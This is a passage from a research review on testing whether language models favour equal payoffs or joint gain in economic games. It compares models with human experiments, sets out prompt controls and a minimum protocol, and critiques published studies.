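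The evidence that more time favours joint gain is fairly consistent, but the evidence about equality is mixed. The experiment compared hurried people with delayed ones, so it cannot separate the effect of hurrying from the effect of waiting. It also did not test whether longer reasoning would move a language model in the same direction. Participants in India were less likely to be joint-gain seekers than those in the US and, by some measures, more likely to be competitive.

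### The same person in different games

Comparisons with people often use the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, α for being behind and β for being ahead. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann tested whether these penalties predict the same person's behaviour in other games in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011). They had 72 students, none of them economists, play four games, and analysed the 61 whose answers gave a clear value for both penalties. They estimated α from the lowest offer each student would accept in an ultimatum game, and β from the choice described earlier between keeping 20 pounds and an equal division of varying size.

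The model predicts that a student with β above 0.5 will offer half of the money when proposing in the ultimatum game. It also predicts that a student with β below 0.3 will contribute nothing to a shared fund in which each pound returns 70 pence to each of the two players. Contributing a pound costs the student 30 pence and gives the other player 70, so it reduces the student's lead by a pound and is worthwhile only if β exceeds 0.3.

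| Prediction | Students it applied to | Students who did it | Rate where it applied | Rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half | 33 of 59 | 29 of 59 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing | 20 of 61 | 17 of 61 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |

The model looks accurate for the group, since the second and third columns match well, but the last two columns show that it predicted individuals poorly. Nearly half of the students who should have offered an equal split did not, and most of those who should have contributed nothing gave something. The last two columns did not differ statistically significantly in either game. The two penalties were also uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 students had α below β, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out.

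The size of α also seems to depend on the game. About two thirds of these students had an α of at least 0.4, which means they put a weight σ of −0.4 or lower on the payoff of someone who is ahead. Charness and Rabin estimated σ at −0.014, mostly from choices in which nobody had made an unfair offer. People who reject a low offer may want to punish the proposer as well as avoid unequal payoffs. A language model tested on decomposed games could therefore look less averse to being behind than people tested on ultimatum games, even if it would make the same choices as people in both types of game.

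#### Individualists who gave up money

Labels from decomposed games may not predict behaviour in strategic games either. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and De Cremer (2005), in *Are Prosocials Unique in Their Egalitarianism?*, classified students with the triple-dominance measure and then had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players received ten coins and could give any number of them to the other, who received twice that number. The partner was really a program. One version gave as many coins as the student had given in the previous round, and the other gave one fewer.

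The 14 individualists raised their gifts by an average of 0.15 coins per round when playing against the program that matched their gifts. They cut their gifts by 0.48 coins per round against the program that gave one coin less than they did, while the prosocial students cut theirs by 0.27. In a second study, gifts fell for 20 rounds against the less generous program and rose again once it began matching them.

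The students earned less by cutting their gifts. Giving all ten coins every round would have earned them 18 coins per round and the program 21, while giving nothing leaves both with ten. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that individualists want equality too. But under the formula, preferring (10, 10) to (18, 21) requires g above 8/3 + w, more than ten times the value of about 0.22 implied by Charness and Rabin's estimates. Reciprocity is a simpler explanation. A student who copied the program's last gift would give one coin less every two rounds until reaching zero. The study is good evidence that people labelled individualists do not always maximize their own payoff, but it does not show that a preference for equality is the reason.

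#### Seeing the partner's choices first

Reciprocity can also affect decomposed games if people see another person's answers before choosing. Zhang and colleagues showed 175 Chinese students a questionnaire that a partner had supposedly completed, with either the equal or the individualistic option circled every time. Students chose the equal option more often after seeing that the partner had circled it. They chose it less often in the version where it didn't have the largest total.

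Students rated equal partners as warmer than individualistic ones, but the difference was smaller when equality reduced the total. In that case, an equal partner also gave the students fewer points, while an individualistic partner gave them as many as before. The smaller difference might therefore reflect the students' self-interest, and not only that people value joint gain in others.

A second study first measured the preferences of 158 students with the SVO slider. The 119 prosocial students had an average index of 0.38, where 0 is pure equality seeking and 1 is pure joint-gain seeking. They varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Those with a higher index chose equality less often when it did not give the largest total. The index therefore predicted choices in a similar task, which is a less demanding test than predicting behaviour in a different kind of game.

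### Comparing a model with people

To compare a model fairly with people, researchers should give both the same items, with the same payoffs and the same account of where the money came from. Any earlier tasks should match too, since a single ultimatum game changed economics students' choices. Researchers should also apply the same exclusion rules to both. If they drop people with inconsistent answers, as Blanco and colleagues did with 11 of their 72 students, they should also drop the model's inconsistent runs.

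Researchers should name the human population they compare a model with. Suppose a model chooses the largest total in treatment P in 45 per cent of its runs. It does so less often than the economics students in Berlin, Munich and Zurich, but more often than every other group in the table. Whether the model is "more egalitarian than people" therefore depends on the group used for comparison.

Researchers should compare the share choosing each option and, where there are enough items, the share of people who follow each motive, because an average can make a model look typical when its choices are not. A model that always picked the middle option in P would give the richest person 11. The averages in the six human groups ranged from 10.0 to 11.9, but only 7 to 22 per cent of people in each group chose that option.

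A model should also be compared with people who had the same role, whether that was dividing money between two strangers or choosing with a payoff of their own. Whether choosers know their role in advance also matters. When Engelmann and Strobel told students their role in two control treatments, choices of the largest total fell by a sixth. The change was not statistically significant, but the groups were small.

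The model's payoffs are usually imaginary, while most of the people in these experiments chose for real money. In the same control treatments, students who were not choosers said what they would have chosen, and their answers did not differ significantly from the real choices. This is some evidence that people choose similarly with imaginary and real money when the sums are small. A researcher who can collect new human data should still include one unpaid group that answers the model's exact prompt and another group that is paid according to its choices.

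Repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from many people. In the largest Zurich group, 52 per cent of 162 people chose the smallest gaps in P, with a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 60 per cent. If a model makes that choice in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, the interval is about 49 to 55 per cent, but it describes only how that model answers that prompt. The people in Zurich might each give the same answer every time, whereas the model's answers vary between runs. To study how much models differ, researchers need to test several and count each as one observation, however often it answers.

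## Controlling the prompt, the role and the answer format

A prompt's layout can strongly affect a model's choices, even when the prompt's meaning and the payoffs stay the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, both with the same persona instruction to be strategic and maximise their payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the instruction was a descriptive bullet list instead of plain prose. The difference was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

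A researcher who used only one of these layouts could have reported that GPT-5.2 cooperates readily or that it rarely does, depending on which one it was. Models also differ, so each control has to be repeated for every model tested. Each control below changes one feature of the prompt and keeps the payoffs the same, unless it tests the payoffs.

### Has the model understood the payoffs?

Experimenters can rule out choices that come from misreading by asking the model, before the test, what each person gets under each option, and what the sum and the gap are. The model fails this check if it gives wrong totals or swaps the recipients. These questions belong in separate conversations from the test, because asking about sums and gaps draws attention to the two aims being tested.

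Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments and found that nearly all left out both comprehension questions and worked examples. They recommend both for complex tasks. But in their own tests, adding an example affected how consistently models divided points with another person, so a study that uses an example also needs to test the prompt without it.

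### Option order and labels

A model may favour a letter or a position regardless of the payoffs. To guard against this, Affonso drew one of six letter pairs, such as J and F, for each trial and randomised the order of the options in every round.

Randomising the labels can also hide a model's habit of choosing one letter. As *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out, a model that always picks the same letter will choose each option about 50 per cent of the time once the labels rotate, just like a model with no preference. Reporting the results for each arrangement separately makes the habit visible. The table shows how often four kinds of agent would choose the equal option in a separating item.

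| Agent | Equal is J, listed first | Equal is J, listed second | Equal is F, listed first | Equal is F, listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality seeker | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers J | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Indifferent or random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Letters and positions have to rotate independently, or an agent that favors a letter looks the same as one that favors a position. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) switched the order of the actions in repeated games and found that the models' bias followed the letter, not the first position.

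The direction of order bias can also depend on the answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which did not use economic games, GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, and towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. The order check therefore has to use the same answer format as the main test.

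*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always labeled the cooperative action A and listed it first. Without rotation, a bias toward either the letter or the first position would raise the cooperation rate. The paper describes this as an unresolved question.

### Answer format and invalid answers

Wang and colleagues also compared open answers, where the model names any amount, with choices from a list of 21 amounts. They tested four models on five decisions in economic games. Using the list significantly changed the results for 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision, and they recommend open answers wherever the task allows.

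The prompt has to list both payoff pairs, but the model can reply with the pair it chooses instead of a letter. If its choices differ between the two reply formats, the format is affecting them.

A program that reads the answers needs a rule for unclear ones. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes marking a reply invalid unless it identifies exactly one of the allowed actions. Researchers usually discard invalid replies and sample again, but only four of the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many there were. Without that number, readers can't tell how much the invalid replies could have changed the result. If a model chooses equality 40 times, the larger total 40 times and gives 20 invalid replies, equal choices make up 50 per cent of the valid replies, but could have made up anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent if all 100 had been valid.

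### Neutral words and no stated goal

Words such as "fair", "share" and "cooperate" suggest an answer. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a moralised description of the prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation compared with a standard description or one that stressed risk, even though the payoffs were identical. A neutral item might read: "Option J: you receive 90 points and the other participant receives 50 points." An experimenter can test how much the wording matters by putting one loaded word back and running the same items again. If the choices change, the weights estimated from the loaded version partly measure a response to that word.

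The prompt must also leave out any stated goal. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named the game and called the moves blue and yellow, but it told the models to maximise their own payoff. Their cooperation could be a strategy for earning more over the hundred rounds, so it is weak evidence of what they would do without that goal.

### The model's role and its partner

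A model can choose for itself ("you receive 90"), play a named character ("you are Player A") or advise someone else. Comparing these roles shows whether a result depends on the role. An adviser may favour its client because that is its job, so a selfish-looking recommendation does not show how the model would treat its own payoff. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that models' measured social value orientation depended on whether they chose for themselves or predicted other people's choices, though the effect varied between models.

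The other participant should be a human in some runs, an AI system in others and unspecified in the rest. Without this control, a model that is especially generous to people could look like one that cares about everyone's payoff. The person writing the prompt should not be the recipient, because developers train models to please their users.

A test can still be valid if the model's choices change with its role or partner, but the results support a narrower claim. If a model equalises payoffs only with humans, the researcher should report that restriction.

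### Fresh conversations, repeated samples and reasoning

Each item should start a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them to stay consistent, or give one person more to make up for an earlier choice. Rerunning the items in a single conversation, in a different order, reveals this carry-over if the choices change.

Wang and colleagues instead recommend asking successive questions in one conversation, as in experiments with people. This suits a direct comparison with human data. They found that putting all 25 questions in a single prompt made the choices of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, much less consistent. They did not test starting a new conversation for each question.

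Repeated samples show how much answers to the same prompt vary. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words. Wang and colleagues found that values from 0 to 1 had no effect on consistency. They suggest using the developer's default and fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. Repeated samples need a recorded list of different seeds.

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Running the test with and without this step shows whether it changes the result. If it does, the weights from one setting do not apply to the other, and the setting that the deployed agent will use matters most. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, found that models which mentioned fairness, altruism or cooperation were more likely to act generously. Separating items allow a stricter check, because mentions of fairness should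 go with the equal option and mentions of the total with the larger sum. If they do not, the written reasons are poor evidence of the motive.

### Payoffs the model may have memorised

Language models' training data includes descriptions of many of these experiments. A model that recognises a published game may repeat the textbook answer or the usual human choice without taking the payoffs into account.

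Researchers disagree about how serious a problem training-data leakage is. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve the solutions to well-known games from their training data, and predicts that models will depart from those solutions in new games. *CHBench* (2025) says that classic games pose no leakage problem, because each is a class of games and not a specific instance. But its prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, which Ye and colleagues call canonical, so that instance is in print. *CHBench* also uses 11 randomly generated games, which are a better safeguard against leakage.

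*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) provides some direct evidence of recognition. It translated the internal activity of a model reasoning about a repeated game into words, and terms such as "strategy" and "behavior" kept appearing. The model probably represented the task as an economic game, but this does not show that it recalled an answer.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) made memorised strategies less useful by adding a random opponent and varying when matches might end. A decomposed game has no opponent, so the payoffs have to change instead. For example, multiplying each payoff by 0.18 and adding 5 turns Charness and Rabin's choice between (400, 400) and (400, 750) into a choice between (77, 77) and (77, 140). The formula with w and g predicts the same choice for both sets of payoffs.

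Rescaling and shifting payoffs can affect choices for reasons other than memorisation, so testing one new version is not enough to identify it. Memorisation is the more likely explanation when several new versions produce similar choices and only the published version produces different ones.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a version of the test with a known right answer. Here, the prompt includes a persona instruction, which is "maximise the total" in one condition and "keep payoffs equal" in another. In the three-item test described earlier, the agent should always choose the unequal option under the first instruction and the equal option under the second.

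These instructions show that the test can register either motive. If a model always chooses equality without an instruction, and still does so when told to maximise the total, it may be unable to compare totals, or the prompt may be pushing it towards equal numbers. Its uninstructed choices are then not good evidence of equality seeking. A model that passes both controls can follow each aim when asked, but its default aim still has to be inferred from the runs without instructions. Each instruction needs at least two layouts, because layout mattered so much in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

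Personas that describe a kind of person are less useful, because there is no known right answer for how a model given one should play. When Wang and colleagues gave models a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation, choices in games changed significantly in 36 per cent of comparisons. Occupation had the largest effect. Such descriptions belong in the prompt only when the study is about them.

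### A worked case: the Federal Reserve study

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to ten open-weight models. In their dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A loses nothing by offering zero. In their pie game, A divides the pot into two accounts and B picks one. A selfish Player A should split the pot evenly, since B will take the larger account.

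Cook and colleagues used the pie game as a sanity check, and the models offered about half. The check is weak because self-interest, a preference for equality and a habit of answering "half" all lead to the same offer.

The dictator game produced much larger differences. The table gives the estimated offers for prompts that did not ask for a rationale, leaving out the negligible effect of pot size.

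| Model | Adviser to A | First person | Told "You are Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 46.4% | 44.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 15.9% | 43.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 29.2% | 51.2% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 36.1% | 44.3% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6% | 48.5% | 48.6% |
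| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 53.9% | 44.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 50.9% | 54.0% |

Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout rose from almost zero as advisers to over 40 per cent as Player A. The published prompts suggest that role was not the only cause. Only the adviser prompt gave A the objective of getting as many points as possible, and the first-person prompt made the user the recipient.

The adviser prompt therefore serves, unintentionally, as a positive control for self-interest, because the right answer is to give zero. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended giving away about half, so they either ignored the objective or misunderstood the game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 per cent by saying that such offers are "commonly accepted", but acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, not here. Asking the models what happens when B refuses might have revealed this confusion.

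#### Masking, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a rent reduction, a sale of yen or a currency trade. Offers generally fell, and both Llama 4 models gave nothing in the yen and currency-trading versions. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise made them rely less on the academic literature. But the disguise also turned the game into a market transaction, where people rarely give discounts for nothing, so the lower offers cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. Changing the amounts but keeping the original wording would test for memorisation more cleanly.

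In the yen versions, selling to a best friend instead of an acquaintance did not significantly change any model's offer. Asking for a rationale cut OLMo 2's offer by 21 percentage points, from about 39 per cent of the pot, but had almost no effect on that model in the undisguised game. The result of a reasoning check done with one wording may therefore not hold for another.

Personas based on 60 fictional people explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent for each of the other six models compared.

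Control vectors had a stronger effect. To make one, Cook and colleagues gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the difference in the model's internal activity and added multiples of it while the model played. This moved offers towards zero or towards half, depending on the direction. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers at extreme settings. These results show that the game can be used to detect selfishness and equality, but they don't show whether it can detect concern for joint gain, because neither prompt mentioned the total.

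#### What the estimates can support

Cook and colleagues fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt model and concluded that most of the language models show more inequality aversion than people do. They measured payoffs as shares of the pot and swapped the usual meanings of α and β, so their α is the penalty for being ahead (ρ) and their β is the penalty for being behind (−σ). The objections below are inferences from the published design.

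Joint-gain seeking could not have appeared, because the pot is a constant sum and every division gives the same total. The penalties were also estimated in logarithms, which forces both to be positive and so excludes the β of −1/2 that a joint-gain seeker needs. The restriction to positive values matters for people too. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, found that 21 of 81 published estimates of the penalty for being behind were zero or negative.

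The choices also cannot determine how strong the aversion is. In the fitted model, the probability of each offer depends only on (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ, where λ is the noise (the inverse of the precision used earlier), so α, β and λ cannot all be determined without a further restriction. Phi 4's estimates, converted from logarithms, are α = 1.48, β = 1.82 and λ = 0.31. An agent with ρ = 0.54, σ = 0.40 and λ = 0.013 would make each offer with the same probability as Phi 4. That agent has w = 0.47 and g = 0.07, so it seeks almost purely joint gain.

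A separate problem is that the human values Cook and colleagues give for comparison do not match Nunnari and Pozzi's averages. The values are equivalent to 0.42 for α, which here is the penalty for being ahead, and 0.49 for β. Nunnari and Pozzi's average for being ahead is 0.290. Their average for being behind is 0.426, which matches the value given for α, but neither average matches the value for β. A later version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), does not resolve the mismatch, as it gives 0.467 for being behind and 0.331 for being ahead.

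If the human figures were corrected, most of the models' estimates would still be higher, and the gap in the estimates for being ahead would grow. But because the size of the penalties is undetermined, the comparison cannot show that models dislike inequality more than people do. The study has much stronger evidence that wording and role change offers, because that evidence comes directly from the choices.

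### A minimum protocol

The following design covers the controls above at modest cost. Its numbers are proposals, and researchers should choose the final values before collecting data.

1. Write 18 items with new payoffs: the three separating items in four sets of amounts, four easy agreement items on which all six motives agree, and the two agreement items that detect a preference for the largest number. Two of the easy items should have an unequal right answer.
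2. Check in separate conversations that the model can state each option's payoffs, sum and gap. Rewrite any item it gets wrong.
3. Give each item in all four arrangements of label and order, with a new conversation each time. These 72 answers make one run.
4. Complete five runs of a baseline prompt that is in the first person, uses neutral words, states no goal and leaves the partner unspecified.
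5. Complete five runs of each of eight variations, changing one thing at a time: layout, Player A role, adviser role, human partner, AI partner, reasoning setting, reply format and published payoffs.
6. Complete five runs of each positive control in each of two layouts.

The test has 13 conditions and 4,680 conversations per model. For each positive control, the model should follow the instruction in at least 44 of the 48 answers to separating items in a run. If the model fails in both layouts, the test cannot support a claim about its motive.

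Ye and colleagues call a finding "scope-limited" if it changes with the role or partner, "implementation-sensitive" if it changes with the layout or labels, and "robust" if it holds across every variation. "Robust" applies only to the conditions tested.

A run should be rejected if more than three of its 72 answers are invalid, or if more than one of its 16 answers to the easy agreement items is wrong. A model answering at random would pass the second test about once in 3,900 runs, and a model that always picks the same letter or position would get eight of the 16 wrong. A run should never be rejected for its choices on the separating items, since that would select for the expected result. Every rejection should be reported, and a condition that loses more than one of its five runs should be called inconclusive instead of being sampled until five pass.

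## What language models choose when they divide payoffs

None of the studies below followed the whole protocol just described, and their conclusions conflict. Some researchers report that language models favour equality, while others report that models favour the largest total even when it leads to severe inequality. What we can infer about motive from each result depends on which motives the study's items could separate and whether the model had a payoff of its own.

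### With a payoff of its own

Early work did not settle whether language models choose joint gain or equal division. In 2023 John Horton gave language models Charness and Rabin's choices. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reports that a model Horton told to care about equity chose equitable outcomes, which was in effect a positive control. Charness and Rabin's choices also cannot distinguish a preference for joint gain from concern for the other person alone.

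In 2024, *LLM economicus?* fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to language models' choices, but none of the parameter values it permits describe a joint-gain seeker. A 2023 study using the SVO slider reported only the angle, which doesn't reliably separate joint-gain seekers from equality seekers. Nobody appears to have published results from the slider's nine secondary items for models released in 2026.

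#### Offers above one half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for stakes of $10 to $10,000. Five of them are open models that ran on a notebook computer. Each model proposed a division either for itself or as an adviser to a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI system.

The table shows each model's average offer across all prompts and how its offer changed when it advised a person. The last column shows the share of its achievable payoff that the model gave up in games it played for itself against another AI system.

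| Model | Average offer | Change when advising (points) | Own payoff forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10.2 | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −1.1 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −12.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −71.6 | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +0.9 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5.3 | 47.2% |

Two models offered more than half on average, and Llama 3.3 offered about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI system. A preference for equality cannot explain such offers, because every dollar beyond half widens the gap between the two players' payoffs. A proposer that is certain the responder will accept gives more than half only if w − g is above 1/2, which means it cares more about the other player's payoff than its own.

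A proposer that is unsure whether its offer will be accepted may offer more than half to raise the expected joint gain. Suppose it is dividing $100, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. It believes the responder will accept $50 with a probability of 90 per cent and $90 with a probability of 99 per cent. The expected joint gain is $90 if it offers $50 and $99 if it offers $90, so a proposer that seeks joint gain offers $90. A selfish proposer offers $50, which earns it $45 on average instead of $9.90. Very generous offers are therefore consistent with both seeking joint gain and caring only about the other player.

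Many of the models' written reasons mentioned the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make a payout more likely. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such reasons do not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. The risk of rejection would also be a poor reason in Llama 3.3's case, because when it was the responder in the same $10 game against another AI system, the lowest share it would accept averaged 2.4 per cent.

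Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models forgo a large share of the payoff they could get as proposers. Their calculation assumes that people accept offers of at least 25 per cent and that AI responders use the model's own average threshold. Under these assumptions, a model dividing $100 with a person can keep at most $75. If it offers $60, it keeps $40 and forgoes 47 per cent of the $75, but the joint gain is still $100. If it offers $20, the person refuses, so the model forgoes the full $75 and the joint gain is zero.

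The measure therefore combines losses from generous offers with losses from stingy ones. GPT-5 mini forwent 96 per cent when it advised a person facing an AI responder, but its offers there averaged less than 2 per cent, so nearly all of that loss must come from offers just below the assumed threshold. Joint gain depends on the rate of rejection, because money that passes from one player to the other does not change the total.

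The effect of role is easier to interpret than in the Federal Reserve study, because Araujo and Uhlig gave neither role an objective. However, they called the task "an economic problem" in the adviser prompts but not in the prompts for a model playing for itself. That wording may have led some models towards the textbook answer of offering almost nothing.

Each tenfold increase in the stake lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 percentage points in four models and raised it by 6 points in Gemma. A single pair of weights would therefore not describe these models at every stake.

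#### Envy-freeness and equitability

Some researchers who study how to divide goods that people value differently use two standards of fairness that are easy to confuse. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. An equality seeker wants an equitable allocation, in which everyone gets the same payoff or, where that is impossible, the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person is as small as it can be.

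Suppose Ann values a painting at 90 and a bicycle at 10, while Ben values the painting at 20 and the bicycle at 30.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Payoffs | Joint gain | Payoff gap | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | Bicycle | (90, 30) | 120 | 60 | Nobody |
| Bicycle | Painting | (10, 20) | 30 | 10 | Both |

The first allocation is envy-free because Ben prefers his bicycle to the painting, even though Ann gets three times as much value as he does. The second has a much smaller gap in value, but Ann and Ben would each rather have what the other got. In this example, the envy-free allocation also produces the larger joint gain. A model may therefore favour envy-free allocations without favouring equal payoffs. When people divide money, however, only an equal division is envy-free, because everyone values a dollar alike.

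#### Judging and swapping shares

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own share of a division. The model plays one of four pirates who have divided ten items, and the prompt states what each item is worth to the model. In some versions, the model says whether its share is acceptable. In others, it may swap shares with another pirate, and the researchers count a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share is fair. Each model answered the same sequences of ten questions that 150 people had already answered.

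The models agreed with the matching person in 55 to 67 per cent of answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, agreed in 61 per cent, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Most models were more likely than people to judge envy-free allocations fair, and less likely to judge allocations fair when they met only weaker standards.

In the swap versions, self-interest predicts the same answers as a strict sense of fairness. A selfish model swaps only when another share is worth more to it, which is never the case in an envy-free allocation, and each swap counts as a judgement that the allocation is unfair. The written reasoning of three models fits this account. When they could swap and the allocation was not envy-free, their reasoning was mainly about their own payoff in 65 to 97 per cent of cases, according to another language model that classified the texts.

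In one version, Han and colleagues also told the model how each swap would affect the other pirate. They sorted the swaps into those that helped both pirates, those that helped only the chooser (selfish) and those that helped only the other (selfless). All the models made mutually helpful swaps in more than 80 per cent of the cases that allowed one, whereas people did so in less than half. Most models never made a selfless swap, although a substantial fraction of people did.

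Han and colleagues link the mutually helpful swaps to earlier evidence that models favour efficiency. These swaps also raise the model's own payoff, so choosing them does not show whether the model is pursuing joint gain or its own. The next table shows why the type of swap is not enough to identify the model's motive. In each case the model starts with 60 and the other pirate with 50.

| Type of swap | Payoffs after it | Joint gain | Payoff gap | Who would make it |
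|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (60, 50) | 110 | 10 | Equality seeker |
| Helps both | (70, 90) | 160 | 20 | Selfish, generous or joint-gain seeker |
| Selfish | (100, 40) | 140 | 60 | Selfish or joint-gain seeker |
| Selfish | (65, 20) | 85 | 45 | Selfish |
| Selfless | (50, 100) | 150 | 50 | Generous or joint-gain seeker |

A model seeking joint gain would make some selfless swaps, as in the last row, so their absence is evidence against joint-gain seeking in most of these models. The evidence is stronger the more often a selfless swap would have produced the largest total. The prompts contained the values needed to calculate this, so researchers could sort the existing answers by joint gain and payoff gap.

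### With no payoff of its own

A model that divides things among others cannot be selfish in the ordinary sense, so researchers have fewer motives to tell apart. The three main studies of such divisions use different tasks and reach different conclusions.

#### Composing an allocation or choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024 on ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe. Each problem has three to six goods and lists what each good is worth to each of several people. The model has to work out the fairest allocation and may leave goods unused. Hosseini and Khanna also wrote their own problems, including one with three goods that the first person values at 45, 20 and 35 and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

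| First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs | Joint gain | Payoff gap | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | (45, 40) | 85 | 5 | Envy-free |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) | 70 | 0 | Equitable |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) | 110 | 20 | Highest lowest payoff |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) | 120 | 40 | Largest joint gain |

A single choice among these allocations distinguishes four aims. The rows also show how much both people can lose by dividing equally, since the third row gives each of them more than the equal allocation does.

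In most of the ten older problems, people chose equal payoffs far more often than the models did. In one of them, 32.6 per cent of people proposed the perfectly equal allocation. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. In nine of the ten problems, people who chose the most equal allocation gave up a lot for equality, since another allocation would have made someone better off and nobody worse off.

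The tenth problem differs because it sets equality against envy-freeness rather than against joint gain. Three people value three goods at (45, 30, 25), (35, 40, 25) and (50, 5, 45), and there are also five units of money to give out. If each person gets one good, in that order, the payoffs before the money are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person makes everyone's payoff 45. Giving it to the third removes all envy, because that person values the first good at 50 and now has 50 as well. The joint gain is 135 in both cases. Among people, 55.1 per cent chose equal payoffs. GPT-4o chose them in 8 per cent of its runs, Gemini in 2 per cent and the other two models in none.

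The models' answers changed when they could choose an allocation from a list instead of composing one. For five of the problems, Hosseini and Khanna offered four or five ready-made allocations, mostly drawn from the most common human answers. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal allocation in more than 60 per cent of runs on every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in more than 70 per cent on all but one. On the problem where GPT-4o had composed the equal allocation only once in 100 runs, both models chose it from the list more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose the equal allocation, and Gemini most often chose the one with the largest total.

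The most likely reason is that the most equal allocation is hard to find. When the value of a share is the sum of its goods, anyone can produce the largest joint gain by giving each good to whoever values it most. Equality can't be reached one good at a time in this way, because each good's effect on the gap between people's payoffs depends on where all the others go. With three people and six goods there are 4,096 allocations, counting those that leave goods unused, and often only one is the most equal. Consistent with this, Hosseini and Khanna found that the models' explanations described handing out goods one by one to people who valued them highly.

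A positive control supports this reading. When the prompt told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced an allocation that did so in about 17 per cent of runs, and the other three models almost never did. A model that fails to equalise payoffs when instructed to may prefer equality but be unable to work out an equal allocation. The composed allocations are therefore weak evidence that these models do not care about equality, though they are still good evidence of what someone would have received by asking them for a fair division.

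The models also treated equal amounts as equal outcomes. In one problem, everyone valued the goods alike, and money could have compensated whoever got the less valuable goods. Every model except GPT-4o split the money equally, which left the payoffs unequal. This resembles the tendency to split money in half in dictator games.

The menu results show only that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet regarded equal payoffs as fair, because the prompt asked for the fairest option. When Hosseini and Khanna replaced the request for fairness with other aims, the models mostly maximised the total payoff.

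#### Workers and revenue

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models as managers. In each of 30 rounds, the model assigns one task to each of four workers. A worker's pay equals the size of the task, but the company's revenue from the task is that size multiplied by the worker's productivity, which is 1, 7, 13 or 19. The prompt gives the model two conflicting goals, to maximise revenue and to minimise differences in workers' total pay, with no instructions on how to weigh them.

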